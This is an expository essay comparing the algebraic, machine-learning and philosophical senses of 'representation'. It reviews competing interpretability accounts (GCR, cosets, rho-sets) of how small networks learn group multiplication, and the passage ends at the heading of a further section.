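# Group representations and mental representation in claims about what neural networks represent

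## Three uses of the word "representation"

In algebra, a representation of a group assigns a matrix to each of the group's elements so that multiplying the matrices reproduces the group's operation. In the philosophy of mind, a representation is a state, such as a belief or a perception, that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. Machine-learning researchers use the word for the list of numbers that a layer of a neural network holds when it processes an input. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) reports that small networks trained to multiply the elements of a group learned matrices of the algebraic kind, and all three uses of the word bear on this finding.

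If the report is right, such a network represents the group in the algebraic sense by definition, because the matrices satisfy the equation that mathematicians require. It also represents the group in the machine-learning sense, whether or not it contains such matrices, because any network that takes in group elements turns them into lists of numbers. Neither kind of representation settles whether the network has states that are *about* the group in the way that a belief is about its subject.

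### Group representations

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The operation must be associative, so that (ab)c = a(bc). One element, the identity, must leave every element it combines with unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity.

The numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 form a small group under addition modulo 5. The operation adds two numbers and takes the remainder after division by 5, so 3 + 4 gives 2. The identity is 0, and the inverse of 2 is 3. The permutations of five objects form a larger group, with 120 elements, where combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other. Order matters in this group, since swapping the first two objects and then the second and third gives a different arrangement from doing the swaps in the reverse order.

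A homomorphism is a map from one group to another that preserves the operation, so that the image of a product is the product of the images. The logarithm is a familiar example. It turns multiplication of positive numbers into addition, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

A group representation is a homomorphism, usually written ρ, from a group into invertible matrices, which are matrices whose effect another matrix can undo. Being a homomorphism means that ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b), so combining a and b by the group's operation and then applying ρ gives the same matrix as multiplying ρ(a) by ρ(b). It follows that ρ sends the identity to the identity matrix and the inverse of an element to the inverse of its matrix, as Laird, Bapat and colleagues (2025) note in *MatrixNet*, a paper about a network designed to learn such matrices.

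For addition modulo 5, it is enough to choose a matrix for 1, because every other element is a sum of 1s. Adding five 1s gives 0, so the chosen matrix must give the identity matrix when multiplied by itself five times over. A fifth of a full turn does this. The element k then becomes a rotation of the plane by 72k degrees:

```
ρ(k) = | cos 72k°   −sin 72k° |
       | sin 72k°    cos 72k° |
```

Since 3 + 4 = 2 in this group, ρ(3) times ρ(4) ought to equal ρ(2). The two matrices, for turns of 216 and 288 degrees, are

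```
ρ(3) = | −0.809    0.588 |     ρ(4) = |  0.309    0.951 |
       | −0.588   −0.809 |            | −0.951    0.309 |
```

The top-left entry of the product is (−0.809)(0.309) + (0.588)(−0.951), which is −0.809. The bottom-left entry is (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951), which is 0.588. Those are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, and the right-hand column works out the same way, so the product is ρ(2). Adding the angles gives the same result, since 216 + 288 = 504 degrees, which is one full circle plus 144 degrees.

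A group representation is irreducible (an irrep) if the only subspaces that all its matrices map to themselves are the whole space and the zero vector. The rotations above form an irrep, because a turn of 72 degrees carries every line through the origin to a different line. (Over the complex numbers, the plane does split in two, but Chughtai and colleagues use real numbers.) The permutations of five objects have a group representation that is not irreducible, in which each permutation's 5×5 matrix shuffles five coordinates in the same way. All of these matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, since shuffling five equal numbers changes nothing. Splitting off the line through that vector leaves a four-dimensional irrep, called the standard irrep. By Maschke's theorem, every group representation of a finite group with real or complex entries splits into irreps in this way.

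The character of a group representation is the trace of each matrix, meaning the sum of its diagonal entries. For the rotations it is 2 cos 72k°, which gives 2, 0.618, −1.618, −1.618 and 0.618 as k runs from 0 to 4. The largest value belongs to the identity, and Chughtai and colleagues explain why this holds for any finite group. Multiplying a d×d matrix ρ(g) by itself enough times gives the identity matrix, so its eigenvalues are complex numbers of size 1. The trace is the sum of these d eigenvalues, so it equals d only if they are all 1, which happens only when ρ(g) is the identity matrix. On their account, the trained networks rely on this fact to pick out the right answer.

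Mathematicians treat two group representations as equivalent if a single change of coordinates, the same for every element, turns one into the other. For finite groups, this happens exactly when their characters agree. Turning the plane clockwise instead of anticlockwise changes the matrices but not the character, so the two representations are equivalent. Turning it by 144k degrees changes the character at k = 1 to −1.618, which gives the group of addition modulo 5 a second two-dimensional irrep.

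A faithful group representation gives different elements different matrices, as the rotations by 72k degrees do. The sign map on permutations is not faithful. Any permutation breaks down into swaps of two objects, and the number of swaps for a given permutation is always even or always odd, however one chooses them. The sign map sends even permutations to 1 and odd ones to −1, treating these numbers as 1×1 matrices. The map preserves the operation; for example, two odd permutations combine into an even one, and (−1)(−1) = 1. But it sends 60 of the 120 permutations of five objects to each number, so the sign doesn't determine the permutation.

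A more extreme example sends every element to 1. The condition then becomes 1 = 1 × 1, which holds for any group, so the map is a group representation even though it doesn't distinguish between any elements. If we know only that something is a group representation, we therefore know little about how much of the group it preserves.

The word "faithful" has a separate meaning in interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. There, a faithful explanation matches what the model does. Chughtai and colleagues use the word in both senses in the same paper.

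### Activation vectors

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, and each later layer turns the previous list into a new one. The last list gives the network's answer. Machine-learning papers usually call each of these lists a representation of the input, though "activation vector" is less ambiguous.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes this sense as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. Its example is an image classifier whose early layers respond to edges and whose later layers respond to parts of objects. The usage descends from a simpler one in computer science, where a representation was the format of stored information. For instance, a computer holds the decimal number 8 as the binary 1000. According to *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020), deep learning adds a change of format to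 suit a task. A grid of pixel brightnesses is convenient for calculating a photograph's average brightness, but much less convenient for detecting whether it contains a cat.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, shows how little this sense can require. In the loosest usage it identifies, any non-constant function of some data represents that data, so a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is. According to a footnote in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), machine-learning papers similarly sometimes use "representation" for any intermediate pattern of activation, whether or not it has a clear role in encoding content.

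Neither the loose machine-learning sense of "representation" nor the group-theoretic sense includes the other. Suppose a network gives each of the numbers 0 to 4 its own list of ten random values and has memorised the twenty-five sums modulo 5. Each list represents its number in the loose sense, although nothing in the lists reflects addition. The map that sends every element of a group to 1 is a group representation, but it fails even the loosest test in machine learning because it doesn't distinguish between elements.

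They can still apply to the same numbers. If the list for k includes cos 72k° and sin 72k°, it has everything needed to write down the rotation matrix for k, and a researcher may call the list a representation in either sense. Chughtai and colleagues warn in a footnote that their use of the word is not the usual one in machine learning. Laird and colleagues also use a footnote to distinguish a "feature representation" from a "group representation".

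Researchers often require more of a representation than a non-constant function. Baker and colleagues distinguish three further requirements: the information in a state is relevant to the system's goals, it is in a format that later stages could read, and later stages do read it. The output of the retina, for example, contains information about which object is in view, but a simple linear readout cannot recover the object from it. A state could also be relevant and easy to read but have no effect on behaviour. In the loosest usage, all of these states are representations, and the further requirements mark some as better than others.

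If representing something means only carrying information about it, as in that usage, there is no such thing as misrepresenting it. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the incoming image, who reaches left for something on the right. We would like to explain the mistake by saying that the visual system misrepresents where things are. That usage rules this explanation out, because the person's internal states depend on the scene as reliably as those of someone without the glasses and carry as much information about it.

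Researchers commonly use kernel alignment to compare activation vectors across networks. They make a table for each network, called a kernel, of how similar its activation vectors are for every pair of inputs, then check whether the tables match. Two networks whose activation vectors placed the numbers 0 to 4 in order around a regular pentagon would have matching kernels, even if the pentagons were tilted differently or involved different neurons. A network whose activation vectors placed the numbers in the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2, which results from rotating by 144k degrees for each number k, would not match them, because 1 and 2 would no longer be neighbours. Landau and Keren accept such comparisons as evidence that networks organise information in similar ways. They object to drawing conclusions from them about what the states are about, because matching kernels do not single out one subject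 matter for either network.

### States with content

Philosophers and cognitive scientists use representations to explain how a person, an animal or a machine manages a task. In the encyclopedia entry *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) defines them as parts of a cognitive system that stand for, or are about, other things, often things outside the system. A representation's content is what it is about, and its vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content.

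Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of a paper map on which two points 6.5 centimetres apart represent that Cardiff is 65 kilometres east of Swansea. The ink and the gap between the points belong to the vehicle. The content is what the map represents about the two cities, and it has a correctness condition, which is a way the world has to be for the map to be right. If a printing error puts the points 9 centimetres apart, the map is still a map of Wales, but it is wrong about the distance.

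A map, though, gets its meaning from the people who make and read it. The philosophical puzzle is about states that have content without a reader. A much-studied candidate is the place cell, a neuron in a rat's hippocampus that fires when the rat is in a particular spot, such as the top-right corner of an enclosure. The firing is the vehicle, and the content, on the usual view, is the rat's location. Shea points out that if the firing represents the wrong location, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses the food. Oddly, the neurons pass on their signals in the same way whether the location is right or wrong. The difference lies outside the animal, yet it seems to explain why the animal fails.

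Many philosophers treat the possibility of error as a test of whether something represents. Martínez lists it among the widely agreed constraints on theories of representation, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same condition to states inside neural networks. The test is hard to pass with correlation alone. Suppose, as Baker and colleagues do for the sake of argument, that an area of the brain responds in the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. One could call the response to an outlet a mistake, but one could equally say that the area represents "a face or something that looks like one", in which case it made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who pressed this point in the 1980s, called it the disjunction problem. Something other than the correlation, such as the task that the response serves, has to rule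 out the second description.

This is why philosophers pay attention to use. An onlooker can work out a tree's age from its rings, but nothing in the tree uses them, so Martínez finds it awkward to call the rings representations. The place cells, by contrast, affect where the rat goes. Philosophers disagree about how important use is, and some look first for a structural similarity between the vehicle and what it represents.

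The terms "vehicle" and "content" also apply readily to machines. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan describes a device that adds. We pair its physical states with numbers so that the states paired with n and m, occurring one after the other, cause the state paired with n + m. The physical states are the vehicles and the numbers are their contents. The pairing preserves addition, much as a homomorphism does. Egan thinks that content requires more than this algebraic structure, and that we also need an account of how assigning contents helps to explain what the system can do.

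In a neural network, the vehicle of a representation might be an activation vector, a direction in activation space, or the activity of a single unit. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a forum post by a philosopher for interpretability researchers, recommends asking separately what a model represents and which part of it does the representing. The post attributes some of the field's confusion to the word "feature", which researchers use both for things inside a network, such as a curve detector, and for things in the input, such as a curve.

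### How the senses compare

| | Group representation | Activation vector | Content-bearing representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the representing | A map ρ from group elements to invertible matrices | The numbers a layer holds for a given input | A vehicle, such as a pattern of neural firing or the ink on a map |
| What is represented | The elements of a group and the way they combine | The input, or anything else the numbers depend on | The content: an object, a property or a state of affairs, which need not exist |
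| Is error possible? | No | Not in the loosest usage; yes, relative to a task | Yes, and many philosophers require it |
| Does use matter? | No | Not in the loosest usage, though researchers often look for it | On many accounts, yes |
| When do two count as the same? | When one change of coordinates turns one into the other | When they give the same pattern of similarities among inputs | When they have the same content, whatever their vehicles |

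The algebraist's and the philosopher's uses of the word differ most in the row on error. Suppose we again use the numbers 0 to 4, but assign to k a rotation by 70k degrees instead of 72k. The condition ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b) still holds for fifteen of the twenty-five pairs; 1 + 1 = 2, for instance, and two turns of 70 degrees make 140. For the ten pairs whose ordinary sum is 5 or more, it fails by 10 degrees. The matrices for 3 and 4, for example, multiply to a turn of 130 degrees, while the matrix for 2 is a turn of 140. This map is measurably close to a group representation of addition modulo 5, but because it fails the condition for some pairs, it is not one, not even a mistaken one. A false belief, by contrast, is still a belief about whatever it gets wrong. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) makes the general point that "misrepresentation is also representation".

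So even an exact check that a network's matrices multiply correctly doesn't show that the network gets anything right. To check that, we need to say what its states represent, and therefore what would make a state wrong.

Poldrack thinks artificial networks can meet the philosopher's standard. He argues that there are far too many possible images for a network to memorise, so one that recognises objects well must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world, and those states play the role philosophers require of a representation. The argument is strongest for networks that process photographs of the physical world. It is less clear how it applies to a network whose inputs are the elements of a finite group, where a complete multiplication table may have only a few thousand entries. Landau and Keren also allow that a network's states could have content, but they want evidence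 in each case of which states are the vehicles, how those states affect later processing, and how they contribute to success and failure at the task.

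## What networks trained on group multiplication have been found to do

Three research teams have analyzed the same kind of small network, trained on group multiplication, and have given three different accounts of how it works. They agree on much of what they measured but disagree about whether the network multiplies matrices, as the algebra suggests, or reaches the right answer in some other way.

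### The task and the network

Chughtai and colleagues trained a network to take two elements of a group, a and b, and output their product ab. Their main example was S5, the group of 120 permutations of five objects. They trained the network on 40% of the 14,400 entries in the group's multiplication table and tested it on the rest. The network received each element as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input showed that the elements were permutations.

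The network has one table of numbers for the left-hand element and another for the right-hand one, a hidden layer of 128 neurons, and an output layer that gives a score to each of the 120 candidate answers. The candidate with the highest score is the network's answer. Nothing nonlinear comes between the tables and the neurons, so each neuron receives one number that depends only on a, plus another that depends only on b. It passes on the sum if the sum is positive and outputs zero otherwise, an operation known as ReLU. The whole network then comes down to one formula:

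```
score(c) = Σ U(c) × ReLU( L(a) + R(b) ),   summed over the 128 neurons
```

Each neuron has its own three lists of 120 numbers, L, R and U, with one number per group element. The three accounts differ on what patterns these lists follow and how the neurons combine. Since a and b are combined only inside the ReLU, any computation equivalent to multiplying them has to start there.

These networks memorise the training examples first and only much later give correct answers for the test pairs, a delayed jump known as grokking. In the main S5 run, memorisation took about 2,000 passes through the training data, and the error on the test pairs fell sharply only after about 87,000. This error, called the loss, is close to zero when a network gives the right answer with confidence, and 4.79 when it gives all 120 candidates the same score.

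### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network follows an algorithm they call group composition via representations (GCR). It uses a group representation ρ and has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the character of abc⁻¹.

The last step picks out the right answer because abc⁻¹ is the identity exactly when c = ab, and the character is largest at the identity. (If ρ is not faithful, other candidates can tie for first place.)

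To add 2 and 4 modulo 5 in this way, we can use the irrep that represents each number k as a rotation by 72k degrees. The matrices for 2 and 4 are rotations by 144 and 288 degrees, so their product is a rotation by 432 degrees, which is equivalent to 72. For each candidate c, the third step rotates the plane back by 72c degrees and takes the trace, which is twice the cosine of the remaining angle. The table also shows the scores from the group's other two-dimensional irrep, the rotations by 144k degrees.

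| Candidate c | Score from the 72k° irrep | Score from the 144k° irrep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −1.62 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.62 | 0.62 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.62 | 0.62 | −1 |

The correct answer, 1, scores highest with either irrep alone. Using both increases its lead over the next-highest answers from 1.38 to 5, because the two irreps score the wrong answers differently. A network can therefore benefit from using several irreps at once.

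GCR generalises an algorithm that Neel Nanda and others had found in a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113. For a handful of frequencies ω, the network's embeddings contained cos ωa, sin ωa, cos ωb and sin ωb. Its neurons contained cos ω(a+b) and sin ω(a+b), and its score for each c was a sum of terms of the form cos ω(a+b−c). Chughtai and colleagues pointed out that the first four quantities are the entries of the rotation matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), that the next two are the entries of ρ(ab), and that cos ω(a+b−c) is half the character of abc⁻¹. Multiplying two rotation matrices gives the trigonometric identities for the cosine and sine of a sum. Each frequency corresponds to an irrep, and addition modulo 113 has 56 two-dimensional irreps. When Chughtai and colleagues trained four one-hidden-layer networks on this task from different random starting points, each network used between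 10 and 15 of the 56, with a different selection each time.

The first and third steps of GCR are easy for a network. The first is a lookup, and the third multiplies each entry of ρ(ab) by a fixed weight that depends on c. The second step requires multiplying two numbers that both vary with the input, which a ReLU layer cannot do directly.

### The evidence for GCR in S5

Apart from the trivial irrep, which sends every element to 1, S5 has six irreps, with dimensions 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used two of them, the one-dimensional sign irrep and the four-dimensional standard irrep.

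The lookup tables supported the first step. Each table could have varied in 120 independent directions but varied in only 17, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of a 4×4 matrix. The sign accounted for about 7% of the variance in each table and the standard irrep for about 93%. The output scores fitted the third step nearly as well. A weighted sum of the two characters explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and replacing the real scores with that sum reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the variance seems to have been mostly noise.

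Of the 128 neurons, 7 dealt with the sign, 119 with the standard irrep, and 2 never switched on. The sign neurons are a simple case of a ReLU layer multiplying. The signs of a and b, written s and t, are each 1 or −1. Some neurons compute ReLU(s + t) or ReLU(−s − t), and one of these is positive whenever the signs agree. Others compute ReLU(s − t) or ReLU(t − s), and one of these is positive whenever they differ. The output weights raise the scores of even permutations when the signs agree and of odd permutations when they differ, which gives the same result as multiplying s by t. Chughtai and colleagues note that this is an exclusive-or gate and would not multiply arbitrary numbers.

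For the standard irrep, they looked for the product ρ(ab) in the neurons' activity. They split the variance of the 119 neurons into parts linear in the entries of ρ(a), ρ(b) and ρ(ab), which accounted for 39.6%, 37.1% and 11.3%, and a remainder of 12.1%. Although the ρ(ab) part was small, the network depended on it. Removing the first two parts did not change the loss, but removing the ρ(ab) part raised it from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than giving every candidate the same score. Removing the corresponding part for the sign irrep raised the loss only to 0.0009. They could also recover the 4×4 matrices almost exactly from the isolated ρ(ab) part by changing coordinates.

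Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups, with both this architecture and a small transformer. The ρ(ab) share ranged from about 8% to 17%, and removing it always ruined performance.

These results show that the neurons' activity contains something that varies with the product ab in the way that ρ(ab) does, and that the network's answer depends on it. They don't show how the network computes it. Chughtai and colleagues traced the multiplication neuron by neuron only for the sign representation. They expected the network to handle larger matrices similarly, and suspected that the unexplained 12% arose because ReLUs can only multiply approximately.

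### Sorting permutations into cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the same architecture and task but came to a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on the permutations of six objects. When they plotted the inputs to individual neurons, they found that many neurons received only a few distinct values, which corresponded to the cosets of a subgroup.

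A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group. For example, the 24 permutations that leave the object in place 5 where it is form a subgroup. Multiplying all 24 on the left by one fixed permutation gives a coset, such as the set of permutations that move the object in place 5 to place 1. There are five such cosets, one for each place where the object can end up, and each of the 120 permutations belongs to exactly one of them.

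Stander and colleagues describe a neuron that detects whether the product ab, meaning b followed by a, belongs to this coset. R(b) depends only on where b moves the object in place 5, and L(a) depends only on which place holds the object that a moves to place 1.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(b), if b moves the object in place 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| L(a), if a moves the object in this place to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

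Suppose b moves the object from place 5 to place 4, and a moves whatever is in place 4 to place 1. Then ab moves the object from place 5 to place 1, and the neuron receives 2 − 2 = 0. The two values cancel whenever they come from the same column, and never otherwise, so their sum is zero exactly when ab is in the coset.

The ReLU also turns negative sums into zeros, so the neuron can be off even when ab is outside the coset. For example, if a had moved the object in place 5 to place 1, the sum would have been 2 − 4 = −2, and the neuron would have stayed off. A second neuron with all the signs reversed is on in these cases. One of the two is therefore on whenever ab is outside the coset, and both are off when it is inside.

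The output weights then lower the scores of the 24 permutations in the coset, relative to the others, whenever either neuron is on. There are 25 combinations of a starting place and a finishing place, and a network with neurons for all of them can rule out every wrong answer. This works because each wrong answer moves at least one object to a place where ab doesn't move it, which lowers its score relative to the correct answer's. The procedure adds pairs of numbers and checks whether they cancel, without multiplying matrices.

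Over 99.2% of the neurons in these networks varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied within the cosets at all. Deleting the neurons that failed this test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. Stander and colleagues also looked for the lookup tables of matrices and the matrix multiplication that GCR describes, but found neither, except for the sign map.

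They did find that the scores correlated with characters, but they explained the correlation differently. A candidate c receives one fewer penalty for each object that c and ab move to the same place. The standard character of abc⁻¹ is the number of these objects minus 1. This is because the trace of a 5×5 permutation matrix is the number of objects it leaves in place, and splitting off the line through (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) reduces the trace by 1. The permutation abc⁻¹ leaves a place alone exactly when ab and c move the same object there. The penalties vary in size with a and b, so the scores follow the character only roughly, but the scores in the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied did not follow it exactly either.

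The variance figures don't establish that the networks use GCR. If we average the output of the first neuron described above over all pairs with the same product, we get 0 when the product is in the coset and 2 when it isn't. Apart from a constant, this average is a linear function of the entries of ρ(ab), so the neuron has a ρ(ab) part even though it only adds two numbers. Splitting up its variance as Chughtai and colleagues did gives 38.8% for ρ(a), 38.8% for ρ(b), 11.8% for ρ(ab) and 10.6% left over, close to the 39.6%, 37.1%, 11.3% and 12.1% that they measured. Removing the ρ(ab) part should also ruin a network that works by cosets, since it is the only part that depends on the product alone. A change of coordinates also recovers the standard matrices from a full set of 25 coset detectors.

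Besides observing the neurons, Stander and colleagues altered the networks to test the coset account, and the following predictions all held. Exchanging the left and right tables should destroy performance, because the two tables sort permutations into different kinds of coset. Reversing the sign of one table should also destroy it, because the values would no longer cancel, but reversing both should be harmless. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should improve performance, because a single neuron would then detect both positive and negative sums. Adding random noise with a mean of 1 should do more damage than noise with a mean of −1, because it pushes sums that ought to be zero above the ReLU's threshold.

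### Vectors that an irrep permutes

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that accounts for both sets of observations. It starts from the 5×5 matrices that shuffle five coordinates, which permute the five vectors with a 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere. Removing each vector's component along (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) leaves five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space, and the matrices of the standard irrep permute them. Wu and colleagues call such a set a ρ-set. It is easier to picture for the permutations of four objects, where the vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron.

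In the networks that fit their account, the three lists of numbers for each neuron have the following form, apart from differences in scale:

```
L(a) = u · ρ(a)w       R(b) = −w · ρ(b)v       U(c) = −u · ρ(c)v
```

The dots are inner products, u and v are vectors from the ρ-set, and w is another vector, which all the neurons for that irrep share. Each list is a weighted sum of the entries of an irrep's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. L(a) is also the inner product of w with ρ(a⁻¹)u, and ρ(a⁻¹)u is always one of the five vectors. L(a) therefore takes at most five values, and it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found. For the neuron in the table above, u is the vector for place 1, v is the vector for place 5, and the inner products of w with the five vectors are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

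Neither of the earlier observations implies the other. The standard character is a weighted sum of matrix entries from one irrep, but it isn't constant on the cosets of any subgroup except the trivial one. Conversely, S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreps, and a function that is constant on cosets will often mix several irreps. So the coset account doesn't explain why each neuron uses only one irrep. Wu and colleagues proved that a list with both properties must have the form they describe.

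They also found a pattern across neurons that the earlier teams had missed. There are neurons for all 25 combinations of u and v, with equal total weight. When this holds, the scores from the standard irrep simplify to

```
score(c) = −Σ u · ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)v × ReLU( w · (u − v) ),   summed over all u and v
```

The score depends on a, b and c only through a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when c = ab. In that case the matrix in the formula is the identity matrix, so the first factor is the inner product of u and v. The terms where u and v are the same vector vanish because the ReLU gives zero. Any two different vectors in the set point more than 90 degrees apart, so their inner product is negative, and the minus sign makes every remaining term add to the score. For a wrong candidate, the matrix maps some of the vectors onto others. The inner products for those pairs become large and positive,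 so the minus sign makes their terms lower the score. Wu and colleagues proved that for the standard irrep the score is highest at the right answer, whatever w is.

On this account, the irrep's matrices describe the network's weights very well, but no step produces the matrix ρ(a)ρ(b). Each neuron compares two vectors by their inner products with w. Wu and colleagues think Chughtai's team identified the weights correctly and treated the ReLU step as a black box.

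### Testing the explanations

Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test of an explanation than whether it fits the measurements. They argue that if we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove that the network is accurate without trying every input. They wrote a program that takes a network and builds an idealised version that follows their explanation exactly. Because the idealised version is symmetric, the right answer outscores the next-best one by the same margin for every pair of inputs, so checking one pair is enough. The program then calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever this limit is smaller than the margin, the real network must also be right.

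They ran the program on 100 networks trained on S5, all of which were almost perfectly accurate. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to try all 14,400 pairs. It could guarantee nothing for about half of the networks. Inspection showed that 45 of the 100 did not fit the explanation, either because w was not the same for all of the neurons or because some combinations of u and v were missing. The average guarantee was 91.7% for the other 55 networks and 50.4% for all 100.

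A similar program based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network. This counts against the coset account as a complete explanation, since many sets of weights could be constant on cosets and still give wrong answers. But this failure is weaker evidence against the coset account than the successes are for Wu and colleagues' own account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and they acknowledge that some of theirs may have been needlessly pessimistic.

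They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the identity, so the networks can't be sorting elements into cosets in any useful way. The results went in the same direction anyway. (These networks had less training, which is why their loss was higher to begin with.)

| Change to the network | S5: accuracy | S5: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
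|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Exchange left and right tables | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of both tables | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Reverse the sign of the left table only | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
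| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

The improvement from the absolute value had looked like especially good evidence for the coset account, and Stander and colleagues had cited it as something GCR doesn't predict. Wu and colleagues explain it without cosets. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the x/2 terms cancel when the neurons' contributions are added up. Switching to the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the scores, which lowers the loss of any network that already gets the answers right. The interventions could have refuted the coset account and didn't, but passing them is weak evidence for it because a network that works differently passes them too.

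### Which irreps a network learns

All three teams found that individual neurons concentrate on single irreps, and this is no longer disputed. They disagree about whether the network multiplies matrices. Chughtai and colleagues traced a multiplication through the neurons for the sign representation, but nobody has done this for irreps with more than one dimension. More recent work has focused on why neurons settle on one irrep and what determines which one.

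Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to prefer low-dimensional irreps. In 50 runs on S5, the sign and standard irreps were the most common and the six-dimensional irrep never appeared, which fits this expectation. But the other four-dimensional irrep, which multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign, appeared much less often than the standard one, and about as often as the five-dimensional irreps.

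Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the ρ-sets. The smallest ρ-set for the standard irrep has 5 vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons, one for each combination of u and v. The smallest for the other four-dimensional irrep has 10 vectors, so its circuit needs 100 neurons. The smallest for the six-dimensional irrep has 20 vectors, so its circuit would need 400 neurons, but the network has only 128.

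He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved that, under certain conditions, neurons settle on single irreps for any finite group. They studied a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU, and trained it on the complete multiplication table. They simplified training by keeping the network's scores small and using an approximation to the loss that is accurate for small scores. From a random starting point, with probability 1, each neuron's three lists end up containing a single non-trivial irrep, along with its complex conjugate if that is different.

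A neuron could combine the d² entries of a d-dimensional irrep's matrices in any way, but the theorem also shows that training reduces the combination to one defined by two vectors, like u · ρ(a)w in Wu and colleagues' account, and aligns the vectors across the three lists. This agrees well with what Wu and colleagues found by inspecting ReLU networks, although the theorem doesn't imply that the vectors belong to a ρ-set.

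Results from networks that square L(a) + R(b) don't settle whether ReLU networks multiply matrices, because squaring produces the term 2L(a)R(b) and so builds multiplication into the network. Chughtai and colleagues had already pointed out that squaring would make the multiplication step easy, whereas a ReLU can only approximate it. He and colleagues also proved that, in a sufficiently wide network, the learned features give the right answer for groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Their evidence for other groups is only experimental.

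The irrep a neuron ends up with seems to depend mostly on its random starting weights. For groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, He and colleagues proved that the irrep with the strongest presence at the start almost always becomes dominant, and that the others fade exponentially fast. Every non-trivial irrep of such a group is equally likely to dominate. In their experiments on the permutations of four objects, where irreps differ in dimension, neurons ended up with the larger ones more often. They attribute this to a d-dimensional irrep having d² matrix entries, which tends to give larger irreps a stronger presence in the random starting weights.

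This seems to conflict with the S5 results, in which the largest irrep never appeared. But He and colleagues counted neurons in a very wide network with squared activations, while Chughtai and colleagues counted how many small ReLU networks relied on each irrep. A large irrep could have an early advantage in many neurons and still not gain the 400 it needs for a complete circuit. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

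Work on modular addition has narrowed down where a multiplication could take place. In a transformer, the attention layer comes before the ReLU neurons and could in principle combine the two inputs into cos ω(a+b) and sin ω(a+b), a mechanism called the "Clock". In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) looked for the Clock in four architectures trained on addition modulo 59, two of them transformers. They did not find it in the input to the first layer of neurons in any of them. Both transformers added the point on a circle for a to the point for b. The network most like the ones above, which keeps the two inputs in separate parts of its embedding, kept the two points separate. The result is informative mainly for the transformers, because in a network with no attention layer a neuron's input is always L(a) + R(b). It leaves the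 ReLU layer as the first place in the transformers where anything like a product could arise.

GCR is still used as an explanation. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) extended it to multiplication modulo a composite number, where some elements have no inverse and the third step breaks down. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 = 12, but 12 has no inverse because no number multiplied by it gives 1. However, 3, 6, 9 and 12 form a group under multiplication modulo 15, with 6 as the identity, and in that group the inverse of 12 is 3. Chen and colleagues propose that a network first works out which of these smaller groups the answer belongs to and then applies GCR within it. In a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 165, they found that a minority of the possible frequencies accounted for over 94% of the structure in the embeddings of each group large enough to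 test. They set out to test hypotheses about the embeddings, the attention layer and the output scores, but not about the step in which the network is supposed to multiply ρ(a) by ρ(b).

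## The view that shared structure is enough for content

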